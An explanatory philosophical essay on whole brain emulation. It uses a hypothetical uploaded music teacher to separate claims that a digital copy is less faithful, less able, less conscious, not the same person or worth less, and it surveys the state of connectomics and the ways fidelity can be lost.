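# Whether a digital mind is a lesser copy of its human original, and how that could be tested

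## What a brain emulation is, and what makes something a copy

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a software model that behaves as that brain did. Nobody has done this for a human. Philosophers have argued about the idea since at least the 1980s, mostly as a thought experiment, while neuroscientists work on the brains of worms, flies and fish. One question is whether the resulting mind would be inferior to the biological original, and what "inferior" could mean.

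Suppose that Ruth, a retired music teacher, agrees to a brain scan near the end of a fatal illness. The scan destroys her brain. Some months later, a program built from the scan starts running on a computer and asks for her husband by his nickname. It remembers the wedding and the names of her early pupils, has her temper, and believes it is Ruth. But it can't recall a holiday that her daughter remembers well, and nobody knows whether the scan missed that memory or Ruth had lost it years before. Her family asks whether the program is a poorer version of her.

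Ruth, the biological person, is the original, and the digital mind is the copy. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, point out that people use "copy" both for a technical process (copying data, brain structure or memories) and for a verdict, as in "it's just a copy", which implies that Ruth is gone and somebody else has taken her place. The family can safely start only with the technical sense, which describes where the digital mind came from and leaves open who it is.

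### Emulation and simulation

A computer model could imitate Ruth in two ways, by simulation or by emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causal process that leads to those results, at some chosen level of detail. The field still uses this distinction, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

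They also give a stricter version in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output. The brain changes state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output depends on its state by a rule g, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own states X(t) and rules F and G simulates the brain if, when it starts from a close enough state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F = f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Because relabelling is allowed, the voltages in the computer don't have to equal those in Ruth's head, as long as each state of her brain has exactly one counterpart and the counterparts follow one another by the same rule.

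No model of a brain could meet this standard if it were applied strictly. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original behave in unrelated ways, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. But living brains still think despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than that noise. The copy could then say something Ruth would not have said on that occasion and still be a good emulation, as long as it is something she might have said.

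*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. Such a model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would draw on the memory trace itself or report that there is none. This contrast is slightly too sharp, since living people also invent memories, and a faithful emulation of such a person would too. A diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of the writer's brain, and better record-keeping would not close the gap. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime of recorded experience and action comes to under 2 × 10^14 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 connection strengths, scattered over a table of 10^22 possible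 connections.

How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. Software that emulates an old computer can copy what the processor and memory do and ignore the electronics underneath, because the machine's logic doesn't depend on the fine detail of its currents. Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence scale separation. Lasers have it, but turbulent fluids don't, so nobody can predict their large-scale flow without modelling the small-scale flow as well. If brains are like turbulence, with molecular events constantly altering thought, emulation at any practical level would fail. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants guessed that the right level was between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Some thought that capturing an individual, rather than a generic human brain, would take more than the spiking network. Seventeen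 years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary biological detail as unresolved.

They also say that an emulation isn't necessarily a faithful one, and that researchers must measure its faithfulness against the biological brain. Ruth's copy could therefore be an emulation in the full sense but a bad one.

### Three routes to a copy

Laboratories already use destructive scanning on animals. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, researchers preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve fibre from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of the nervous system. To turn the connectome into a running simulation, modellers add equations for how each neuron responds, ideally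 fitted to recordings from the same brain while it was alive.

A non-destructive scan would leave Ruth as she was, but physical limits make one hard to achieve. Living brains move. In cats, each heartbeat shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres, thousands of times the width of the finest nerve fibres. Sandberg and Bostrom judged magnetic resonance imaging the only non-invasive method that might work in principle, but they nearly ruled it out because the diffusion of water in living tissue blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres. The workshop's target resolution was near 5 nanometres. The remaining options are speculative, such as swarms of microscopic probes that would sit on the neurons and record them. If somebody did build such a scanner, Ruth and her copy would both exist afterwards, a situation that philosophers call branching.

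In gradual replacement, a device takes over the work of one neuron in a living brain, exchanging the same signals with its neighbours. Other devices then replace the remaining neurons one at a time until no biological ones are left. Many people find this less frightening than a scan because there is no moment at which Ruth obviously stops existing. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that it will come before scanning, because the equipment would have to read a living, changing brain and connect to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre, and anyone with that equipment could more easily take the brain apart and scan it.

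Wiley and Koene add a variant in which artificial neurons first observe all the biological ones and then replace them all at once. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that engineers could use the data from a destructive scan to build a physical network identical, atom for atom, to the one that replacement produces. Because the two networks would be identical, the copy would remember and play the piano equally well by either route, but the route could still matter to whether the copy is Ruth.

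### Sameness, substrate and function

When Ruth's husband asks whether the copy is "the same", he may be asking whether it is like the original or whether the two are one person. Philosophers call exact likeness qualitative identity. Two prints of one photograph have it, but they are still two prints. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing. If Ruth paints her old bicycle green, it looks different but is still the same bicycle. People change far more, yet Wiley and Koene observe that nobody thinks a child has to die for the adult to appear.

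So the copy could be Ruth despite many differences, or someone else even if it matched her in every respect. Measuring the likeness more precisely will not by itself settle which is true, and theories of personal identity differ on what would.

The substrate is the physical material that carries out a process. Ruth's substrate was living neurons, and her copy's is computer chips. Whether that difference matters for a mind depends a good deal on whether functionalism is right. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it leads to. Similarly, a wind-up clock and a phone app are both alarm clocks because they keep time and make a noise at the set hour. Pain is caused by injury, makes the sufferer want it to stop, and makes the hand pull back from the stove. For a functionalist, if some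 state of the copy plays that whole role, the copy is in pain, whatever it runs on.

Sandberg and Bostrom use a related term, multiple realizability, for the claim that different physical states can give rise to the same mental state. If functionalism is true, running on chips does not by itself make the copy a lesser mind, and any shortfall must come from causal roles that the model failed to reproduce. Functionalism alone does not determine how fine-grained those roles are. A fairly coarse model of Ruth may be enough if only broad patterns of thought and action count, but a much more detailed one is needed if every exchange between neurons counts.

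### The 2008 success ladder

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the possible achievements of brain emulation, from an inventory of parts up to the survival of a person. The criteria in the middle column below are theirs, and the evidence in the last column is inferred from those criteria.

| Rung | What it requires | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions | Laboratory measurements of cells and molecules |
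| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | Checks on image resolution and lost sections |
| 2. Brain database | A match between each scanned object and an object in the model | Error rates in tracing and labelling |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | Basic brain-like activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness | Comparison with recordings from living brains |
| 4. Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning | Tests of behaviour and learning against human norms |
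| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one brain, closer to it than to any other | Records of the original, and of other people for contrast |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | Acceptance in a particular social role | The judgement of colleagues, friends and relatives |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's | A theory that links physical processes to experience |
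| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original mind | Philosophical argument about what survival consists in |

Individual brain emulation is the level of success Ruth's family would probably care about first, and its criteria are surprisingly lenient. The copy must resemble her brain more than any other brain, and it must keep "most" of her memories and skills. A copy that had lost a fifth of her past could qualify, since it would still be closer to Ruth than to her sister. The roadmap's definition of success therefore allows a degraded copy. Applying it requires good records of Ruth from before the scan and comparable records of other people, because many of her answers will be ones any retired music teacher would give.

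For social role-fit emulation, the copy has to do a job or fill a social role outside the laboratory, and other people have to accept it there. In the extreme case, Sandberg and Bostrom imagine a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew Ruth exchange messages with an unseen partner and cannot tell whether the replies come from her or from the copy. The result depends on these people's judgment, which their hopes and blind spots can distort. A simulation might also pass without reproducing anything that went on in her brain, so a model can reach this level without reaching the one below it.

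For mind emulation, the copy must have the kind of experiences that Ruth's brain would have produced. This criterion assumes multiple realizability, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom say that the criteria up to social role-fit need no strong assumption about the nature of mind. They add that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. That is open to doubt, because the success would be apparent in what copies say and do, and someone who doubts that copies have experiences already expects them to say and do those things.

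Personal identity emulation requires that the copy be Ruth, or at least a "surviving continuer" of her. Sandberg and Bostrom tie it to self-concern, so the question is whether it would be rational for Ruth, the evening before the scan, to dread the copy's future headaches as she dreads her own and to look forward to its concerts. No instrument measures whether such concern is rational.

They concede that the top three rungs are poorly understood and hard to turn into tests, and that it is unclear how these rungs relate to one another or whether rungs 4 and 5 guarantee them. They include the top three for their philosophical interest but limit the roadmap to rungs 1 to 5.

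### Where the science stands

Human neuroscience is near the bottom of that ladder. Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues counted about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, along with maps of the larval and adult fruit fly. On 3 September 2026, a consortium published the largest so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years. There is not yet a fully proofread map of the larval zebrafish brain.

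A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as that fly. Januszewski and Jain describe modelling them as out of reach. By September 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to single connections was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. People had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

Even a finished map of a brain's connections leaves out, among other things, how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, and what happens when a signalling chemical such as octopamine floods the system. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, lists these omissions in response to the start-up Eon Systems' claim in March 2026 to have uploaded a fruit fly. If memories depend on the strength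 of connections, as is usually thought, a copy of Ruth that had only her wiring might have very few of her memories.

A model with as many neurons as a person still falls short of the complete scan on rung 1b if it isn't built from a real wiring diagram. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran such a model, with 86 billion simulated neurons, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. It simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 connections, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number.

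Recording is further behind than mapping. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which researchers had recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually and at the same time. Larval zebrafish came closest, at around 80% of the brain, followed by *C. elegans*, at about half of the nervous system. These recordings generally lasted minutes to hours and were too slow to catch individual nerve impulses. In mice, the best recordings reached about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Modellers need records of both wiring and activity from the same individual to learn how wiring gives rise to activity, but such records are very rare. Google's researchers and their partners have released a preliminary set for a single larval zebrafish, but none exists for the whole brain of any mammal.

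## Five claims that "a lesser copy" can make

Suppose Ruth's daughter talks to the program for a week and decides that it is a lesser copy of her mother. She could be making any of five separate claims: that it is less like Ruth than it ought to be, that it can't do what Ruth could do, that its experience is dimmer than Ruth's was or absent altogether, that it isn't Ruth, or that it matters less than Ruth did. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

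### What each claim means

The likeness claim is that the copy corresponds poorly to Ruth. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how closely an emulation made from a person's brain scans corresponds to that person. They propose to measure it by comparing the two on many standard psychological tests and on personal ones, such as whether the copy can retrieve particular memories. They stress that the scores are for judging how well the two match and that a higher score isn't an aim in itself, so if Ruth had dyslexia, they would expect a faithful copy to have it too.

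The evidence for this claim comes from comparing records of Ruth with records of the copy. A mere simulation could match her behaviour, so records of her brain activity would count as well. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's by no more than brain activity differs between individuals.

The ability claim is that the copy does things less well than Ruth did, such as reading a page, planning a journey or playing a sonata. The evidence is how well each of them performs, judged by the standard of the task. The same scores can also be used to test how closely the copy matches Ruth. If Ruth got 70 out of 100 on a reading test and the copy gets 95, the 25-point difference means that the copy is better at the test, but also that it differs from her.

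The experience claim is that the copy has a poorer inner life than Ruth, or none at all. Koene (2006) had the milder version in mind when he wrote that experience in the new substrate must not be "a washed-out copy". Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that the quality of experience varies with the scope of awareness, the strength of pleasures and pains, and the intensity of desires and moods. A copy might notice less of its surroundings than Ruth did and still grieve as strongly.

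Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Hauskeller (2012), in *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading*, argues that there is little reason to expect even an exact functional copy of a brain to have experiences like the original's, if it has any. Nobody can observe another mind's experience directly, so any test has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the copy's reports and internal workings, and on a theory that connects this evidence with experience.

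The identity claim is that the copy is not numerically the same person as Ruth. Unlike the other claims, it doesn't obviously come in degrees. If the copy isn't Ruth, it is somebody else (or nobody), not a slightly worse Ruth. The relevant facts include how the copy was made and whether the original is still alive, but whether and how they matter depends on one's theory of personal identity.

The copy's own conviction that it is Ruth is very weak evidence. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, one respondent remarked that if someone was enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation, a faithful emulation would be enthusiastic too, simply because it was faithful. By the same reasoning, a faithful copy of a sceptic might insist that the sceptic was dead.

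The worth claim is that the copy matters less than Ruth, or that people owe it less. Philosophers usually discuss the first version in terms of moral status. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky adopt the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition, under which something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that there are things people may or may not do to it for its own sake. A rock has none, and a mouse has some if it can feel pain.

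Two beings can have the same moral status even if a particular person owes them different things. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of parents, who may have special obligations to their own children while recognising that other children count just as much. Ruth's husband might likewise owe the copy less than he owed Ruth, even if the copy's moral status is no lower than hers.

No measurement can establish the worth claim without a moral premise. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), a paper on a theory that treats persons as informational states, warns against inferring that two identical states always have the same moral status. That conclusion needs further premises about consciousness, welfare and identity. Findings about the copy's experience or abilities could be evidence of its worth only for someone who had already decided how much those things matter.

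### Cases that separate the claims

One claim entails another only if the first cannot be true while the second is false. A single coherent case in which that happens shows that the first does not entail the second, even if nobody could build what it describes. The table below gives verdicts on five imagined copies of Ruth, assuming that a good copy can be conscious and can be Ruth unless the case rules this out. *Replication Ethics* (2017) likewise assumes, for simplicity, that emulations function, are conscious and preserve identity, but acknowledges that these assumptions could be false.

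| Imagined copy | Less like Ruth? | Less able? | Poorer or no experience? | Not Ruth? | Worth less or owed less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has lost her dyslexia | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Behaves perfectly but experiences nothing | Not in behaviour | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Has amnesia but vivid experience | Yes | Yes, at recall | No | Disputed | No |
| Is perfect, but Ruth is still alive | No | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
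| Is exact but runs slowly | No | Yes, against the clock | No | No | No |

Suppose Ruth struggled to read all her life and the copy reads easily. By Linssen and Koene's measure this is an error, because the engineers have failed to reproduce part of her. It is also an improvement in ability. Reading fluently doesn't make the copy's experience fainter, and if the living Ruth's dyslexia disappeared overnight, she would still be Ruth and would matter as much as before. So the likeness claim can be true when the other four are false.

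The copy without experience has Ruth's opinions and laughs at her jokes, but it feels nothing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, from sapience, the capacities that go with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. This copy would be sapient without being sentient. Whether such a being is possible is disputed. If it is possible, a copy could keep Ruth's behaviour and abilities without having any experiences.

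It is less clear how a lack of experience would affect the copy's worth. According to *Replication Ethics*, emulations without consciousness would presumably have no ethical weight. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether a person without sentience would have moral status, and note that the question has received little attention. The conclusion in *Replication Ethics* depends on the moral premise that only conscious beings count. Poorer experience is a simpler case, because it need not reduce a person's worth. During a depression, food and music might have given Ruth almost no pleasure, but she would still have been the same person and her family would have owed her no less.

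Amnesia could result from an ordinary scanning error. Linssen and Koene describe a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain in which human checking suggested that the software had missed some connections between neurons. If such connections hold memories, the same kind of error in Ruth's scan could erase or distort some of her memories. The copy might then have no memory of her wedding and be unable to name a single pupil, yet hear a Schubert song as vividly as she ever did. It would be much less like Ruth and much worse at recall, but its present experience would be just as rich. Some memory-based theories of identity might deny that it was Ruth. But severe amnesia doesn't lower a person's moral status, and the copy's amnesia gives no reason to treat it differently.

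Suppose a harmless scan produces a perfect copy of Ruth, one that matches her in every detail at that moment. Ruth then goes home and drinks a cup of tea, and the copy does not. One thing can't both drink the tea and not drink it, so on the usual understanding of numerical identity the copy isn't the woman who went home. That doesn't make it less like her, less able or less conscious.

Being a different person doesn't make the copy worth less either, since Ruth's sister is also a different person and isn't worth less for it. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions supporters of emulation who see the copy's separateness as a reason to protect it, because they believe that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person and that ending it would be a death.

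The perfect copy also shows that somebody could hold the worth claim without holding any of the others. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that if other copies of an emulated brain exist, deleting one seems at worst like damaging property, because somebody can restore it from a backup. The essay conjectures that living brains can't be copied this way. On that view, people might owe an emulation less simply because it can be copied, even if it were as able and conscious as Ruth, and even if it were Ruth. The view is coherent, whether or not being copyable is a good reason to owe an emulation less.

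The slow copy goes through exactly the states that Ruth's brain would have gone through, but takes longer. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap counts an emulation as successful if it produces the same behaviour, "possibly with a speed difference". At the Fudan model's speed, 1/120th of natural speed, one hour of the copy's thinking would take five days. It couldn't follow a spoken sentence or accompany a singer, and it would be less able than Ruth at any task with a deadline. Given enough time, it could correct the mistakes in a pupil's composition as well as she could.

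Bostrom and Shulman think that subjective time depends on the speed of computation, so that running the same computation faster gives the same quantity and quality of experience. The same should apply to running it slower. If the copy had an hour-long headache, it would then feel an hour of pain spread over five days of clock time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without argument, that when the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective duration is what counts. Under that principle, people have as much reason to prevent the copy's headache as they had to prevent Ruth's.

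So none of the five claims entails another, but they can still be connected. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap observes that a part-for-part material copy of a brain appears to meet every criterion of success except possibly personal identity. If experience depends entirely on physical structure, a physically perfect copy could not have poorer experience than the original. But no practical copy would be physically perfect, so someone has to show which differences matter.

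### The step from "different" to "inferior"

Many people would skip that work and reason roughly as follows:

1. The digital mind is a copy of Ruth.
2. It differs from Ruth.
3. A copy that differs from its original is a lesser copy.
4. So the digital mind is a lesser copy of Ruth.
5. So the digital mind is a lesser mind than Ruth's.

The second premise is hard to deny. *Why we'll never be downloaded*, a blog post, defends it by arguing that physical differences inevitably bring causal differences. A mind moved from living tissue to electronic hardware will lack many properties of the biological mind and gain many new ones. But the post concludes only that the result would not be "the same", not that it would be worse.

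The third premise is true if "lesser" means "less faithful", although even then some differences may be too small to matter. Koene hypothesizes that groups of neurons have a normal range of responses, and that changes to a group's individual parts don't matter as long as the group stays within that range.

The mistake comes between lines 4 and 5. In line 4, "lesser" means that the copy matches Ruth badly. In line 5 it means that the copy is bad as a mind, and nothing in the argument supports that.

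Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) explains why this kind of slip is easy to make. Geach distinguished two kinds of adjective by how they combine with nouns. A red book is a book and is red, but "small elephant" can't be split into "it is an elephant" and "it is small". If it could, a small elephant would be a small animal, since every elephant is an animal. "Small" takes its standard from the noun. Geach argued that "good" and "bad" always work like this, so a good tennis stroke is a human act but not necessarily a good human act. "Lesser" works the same way here. A copy of Ruth is judged against Ruth, while a mind would be judged by something like how well it thinks or how rich its experience is.

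*What Is an Attributive Adjective?* objects that Geach never explained what it means for a phrase to "split up logically", so readers have to work it out from his examples. This is a fair complaint about his general theory, but the argument about Ruth depends only on the narrower point that one can't swap the noun and keep the adjective. The dyslexia case already shows this, because a copy that reads better than Ruth is a worse copy of her but, in that respect, a better mind.

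The symmetry of distance is another reason to reject the step. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, an article on how scientists compare brains with AI models, notes that the most versatile measures of likeness are true distances, which are symmetric. By such a measure, Ruth is as far from her copy as the copy is from her. So if distance alone made a mind inferior, Ruth and her copy would be equally inferior to each other.

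Some people go further and conclude that a mind on a computer is worth less than a biological one. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, compares this with the idea that people of one skin colour are worth more than people of another. He adds that someone could consistently believe that a particular substrate is essential to a person's identity without believing that it makes anyone morally superior. Even if Ruth couldn't survive on a computer, it wouldn't follow that the mind on the computer was worth less than her.

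Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend the principle that when two minds work alike and have the same experiences, a difference in substrate alone does not give them different moral status. They defend a parallel principle for beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Both principles apply only when function and experience are equal, so neither covers a copy that lacks experience or important functions. Bostrom and Shulman note possible exceptions, such as theories on which a being's relationships help determine its moral status.

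### Repairing the argument

The argument needs a premise about which differences make things worse. The best candidate is that a difference is a loss when it removes something the original had reason to value. With that premise, the argument becomes:

1. The copy lacks something that Ruth had.
2. Ruth had reason to value it.
3. Lacking something that the original had reason to value is a loss.
4. So the copy has suffered a loss in that respect.

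This version keeps the same meaning throughout, but its conclusion is more modest. We would have to weigh any gains against the loss before calling the copy worse off overall. The premise also depends on what Ruth had reason to value, which may differ from what she did value. She may have had reason to value her sense of smell without ever thinking about it, and she may have been very attached to cigarettes without good reason.

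In the dyslexia case, the repair usually gives the expected answer. If dyslexia only made Ruth's life harder, its disappearance is no loss. But if she had learned most of her music by ear because reading was slow, and that way of listening was central to her teaching, then a copy that no longer listens that way has lost something, however well it reads.

This resembles a long-running dispute about disability. On the mere-difference view, disability makes people different but does not by itself make them worse off. On the bad-difference view, it tends to reduce wellbeing, and not only through social barriers and stigma. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) defends the mere-difference view against philosophers who treat the badness of disability as obvious. She argues that ignoring marginalised groups' reports about their own lives has often led to harmful mistakes,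 and she cites evidence that non-disabled people are very bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. She doesn't claim that disabled people's testimony is infallible, or that disability is never a disadvantage. Andrić and Wündisch (2015) argue against the mere-difference view in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?*.

Barnes's argument cautions against an assumption Ruth's daughter might make, that the copy must be miserable because she would hate to live in a computer. It helps less with the copy that has no experience. Nobody doubts that disabled people have experiences to report, but this copy would report a contented life whether or not it had one. The repair still implies that losing all experience would be an enormous loss, because Ruth had reason to value having experiences, perhaps more than anything else. But it can't show whether that loss has happened.

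The amnesia case is easier. Ruth had reason to value remembering her wedding, so the missing memory is a loss, even if the copy is cheerful without it. She may have had no reason to value remembering a car crash that gave her nightmares. The repair therefore has to assess each memory separately, because a count of the surviving memories wouldn't show which ones she had reason to value.

The claim can also be statistical. *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* argues that the best form of that view is that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. Similarly, somebody could claim that copies with amnesia are likely to be worse off than copies without it. A few happy amnesiacs wouldn't refute this. Testing it directly would take many copies, and none exist at present.

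If the copy is perfect and Ruth is still alive, the copy lacks only the property of being the woman who went home, which doesn't count as a loss under the repair. Ruth may have had good reason to care about her own survival, but she has survived. If she dies the following year, whether there is a loss depends on whether she had reason to care about being numerically the same person, or only about things that usually come with it, such as having her projects continue. The repair gives no way to settle that question.

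The slow copy can no longer talk with Ruth's family at their pace, an ability Ruth had reason to value. But this loss depends on the copy's surroundings, since it wouldn't notice anything wrong among other copies running at the same speed. Linssen and Koene add that, given enough computing power, changing an emulation's speed would be almost trivial, so faster hardware could restore this ability.

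Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation would need a detailed model of the original's body or could manage with a generic one. A different body could undo learned skills, such as Ruth's piano technique, which was fitted to her own hands. The opposing view is that a simpler body would be enough if it gave the brain working feedback from its environment and the brain could adapt. If the copy relearned the piano in a month, most of the loss would be temporary, unless Ruth had reason to value playing with those particular hands.

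One weakness of the repair is that the copy's reasons may stop matching Ruth's. Linssen and Koene expect a person's needs, desires and goals to shift after leaving a biological body. Ruth loved cooking, but a copy that never gets hungry might not care about it. It would be odd to call the copy badly off for lacking something it has no use for, although something Ruth valued has certainly been lost. So the repair is better suited to judging what was lost in copying than how well the copy's life is going.

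It also doesn't support the worth claim. People don't lose moral status when they lose their memory or hearing, and they may be entitled to more help than before. Linssen and Koene suggest that the company running an emulation could be liable for harm caused by running it at too low a fidelity for a long time. If the copy has moral status, its operators could owe it more because of a serious loss.

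## Fidelity, and how much difference counts as a loss

Any copy of Ruth that engineers could build would leave something out. Some omissions would do no harm, and others might leave the copy without a decade of memories or the ability to form new ones. Ruth's family would need to know how a copy loses detail and what each kind of loss would probably do before they could say how much loss is too much.

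### How a copy loses detail

If the software that reconstructs Ruth's wiring misses some of her synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals another, the copy may have amnesia, as Linssen and Koene warn. Its severity would depend on where the missing synapses are and how redundantly the brain stores memories. If each memory depends on many thousands of synapses, a random loss of one in a thousand might make no noticeable difference. The same number of errors in one small region could erase her memories of most of a decade. Running the software for longer would catch more errors, but fewer with each additional hour, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

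A scan of a dead brain also records its structure but not what it was doing before death. Whatever Ruth had in mind at the end existed only as a pattern of firing neurons and shifting chemical concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect the copy to have amnesia for the period just before the scan. They don't expect it to lose her character, because people have kept theirs after comas, and after near-drowning in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity.

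Modellers lose more detail when they choose what to include. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond to other signals. Researchers knew of more than 200 by 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought a model would probably need all their interactions because neuromodulators affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that models still largely omit them. A copy of Ruth without neuromodulators might lack her moods even if it included all her synapses.

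Average values might not be good enough either. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. Researchers have linked a common variant of its gene to better working memory. If Ruth had that variant and the modellers used a typical value, even a perfectly wired copy of her might lose track of long sentences that she could follow.

A copy could also have all of Ruth's memories but be unable to form new ones. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and over months neurons grow new branches and withdraw old ones. If modellers freeze the connections as the scan found them, the copy will recognise Ruth's husband but forget this morning's visit once it leaves working memory, like a person with anterograde amnesia. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that modellers could probably ignore the growth of new neurons in a copy that only has to stay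 faithful for a few days. But some synaptic contacts in the adult brain change within hours, so a copy meant to live for years would need connections that can change.

Leaving out the body causes other problems. Without a spinal cord the copy could be paralysed, although Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people with spinal injuries don't lose their personal identity. Including the cord would add little computation, since it has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain. The body's chemistry is harder to simulate. Hormones, nutrients and dissolved gases constantly affect the brain, mostly without the person noticing. A generic body's hormone levels would differ from Ruth's, so her copy might be irritable or sleepy when she would not have been.

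Even a perfect model can go wrong when a computer runs it, because digital computers advance a simulation in discrete time steps. If two of Ruth's neurons would have fired 0.3 milliseconds apart, a program with a one-millisecond step may treat them as firing together. A third neuron that responds to simultaneous signals then fires when it shouldn't. Linssen and Koene report that overly large steps make neurons in a network fire in artificial synchrony, and that this gradually disappears as the steps get smaller. Excessive synchrony is a feature of epileptic seizures in living brains, though nobody knows whether the artificial kind would affect a copy similarly. Halving the step roughly doubles the computation, so there is a financial incentive to keep it large.

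The computer also has to round numbers. If it stores a quantity in M bits, it can distinguish 2^M levels, and Sandberg and Bostrom give the resulting ratio of signal to rounding error as about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels. For 8 bits, which some brain models use, this gives 256 levels and about 48 decibels. They think engineers can fairly easily make the rounding error smaller than the brain's own noise. But a value precise enough to pass on a signal may be too coarse for learning. If an hour of piano practice should strengthen a synapse by a tenth of a level, ordinary rounding will erase the change every time, so the copy could practise for a year without improving.

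Several small losses may add up to a large one. Linssen and Koene compare this to genetics, where studies of over 200,000 people have found hundreds of gene variants that each account for a tiny part of the differences in intelligence. This shows that small effects can accumulate, but it is weaker evidence for their further suggestion that small effects can interact to produce large ones. Some simplifications might do no harm. For example, a copy probably doesn't need to be able to run short of oxygen, as a living brain can.

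Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a model at the highest possible resolution, simplifying it step by step, and noting when its behaviour starts to change. Neuroscientists already do something similar with single cells. They divide a model neuron into thousands of small compartments and then merge them, and the error increases gradually as the number of compartments falls. According to Linssen and Koene, no established rule determines how many compartments are enough, because the answer depends partly on which inputs researchers test. So there may be no natural point at which a simplified copy of Ruth becomes inadequate.

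### Why an exact match is the wrong standard

Even if engineers avoided all these losses, the copy would soon stop doing exactly what Ruth would have done, because the brain is probably a chaotic system. In such a system, an initial gap δ(0) between two states grows to roughly δ(0) × e^(λt) after time t, where λ sets how fast the gap widens. If, hypothetically, the gap doubled every second, two copies that started one part in a billion apart would be completely out of step in about 30 seconds, since 2^30 is about a billion. Starting them a thousand times closer together would delay this by only about ten seconds.

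Such differences can affect behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. Two digital copies could stay identical if they ran the same program with the same inputs and the same sequence of pseudorandom numbers. But once Ruth's husband talked to one and her daughter to the other, the copies would diverge.

The roadmap's softer standard allows for this, since the copy only has to stay within the range of behaviour expected of Ruth. Sandberg and Bostrom would even add noise, using a random-number generator or a physical device, because chance affects real neurons. Some processes in a synapse involve so few molecules that one random encounter can determine whether a chain of reactions starts.

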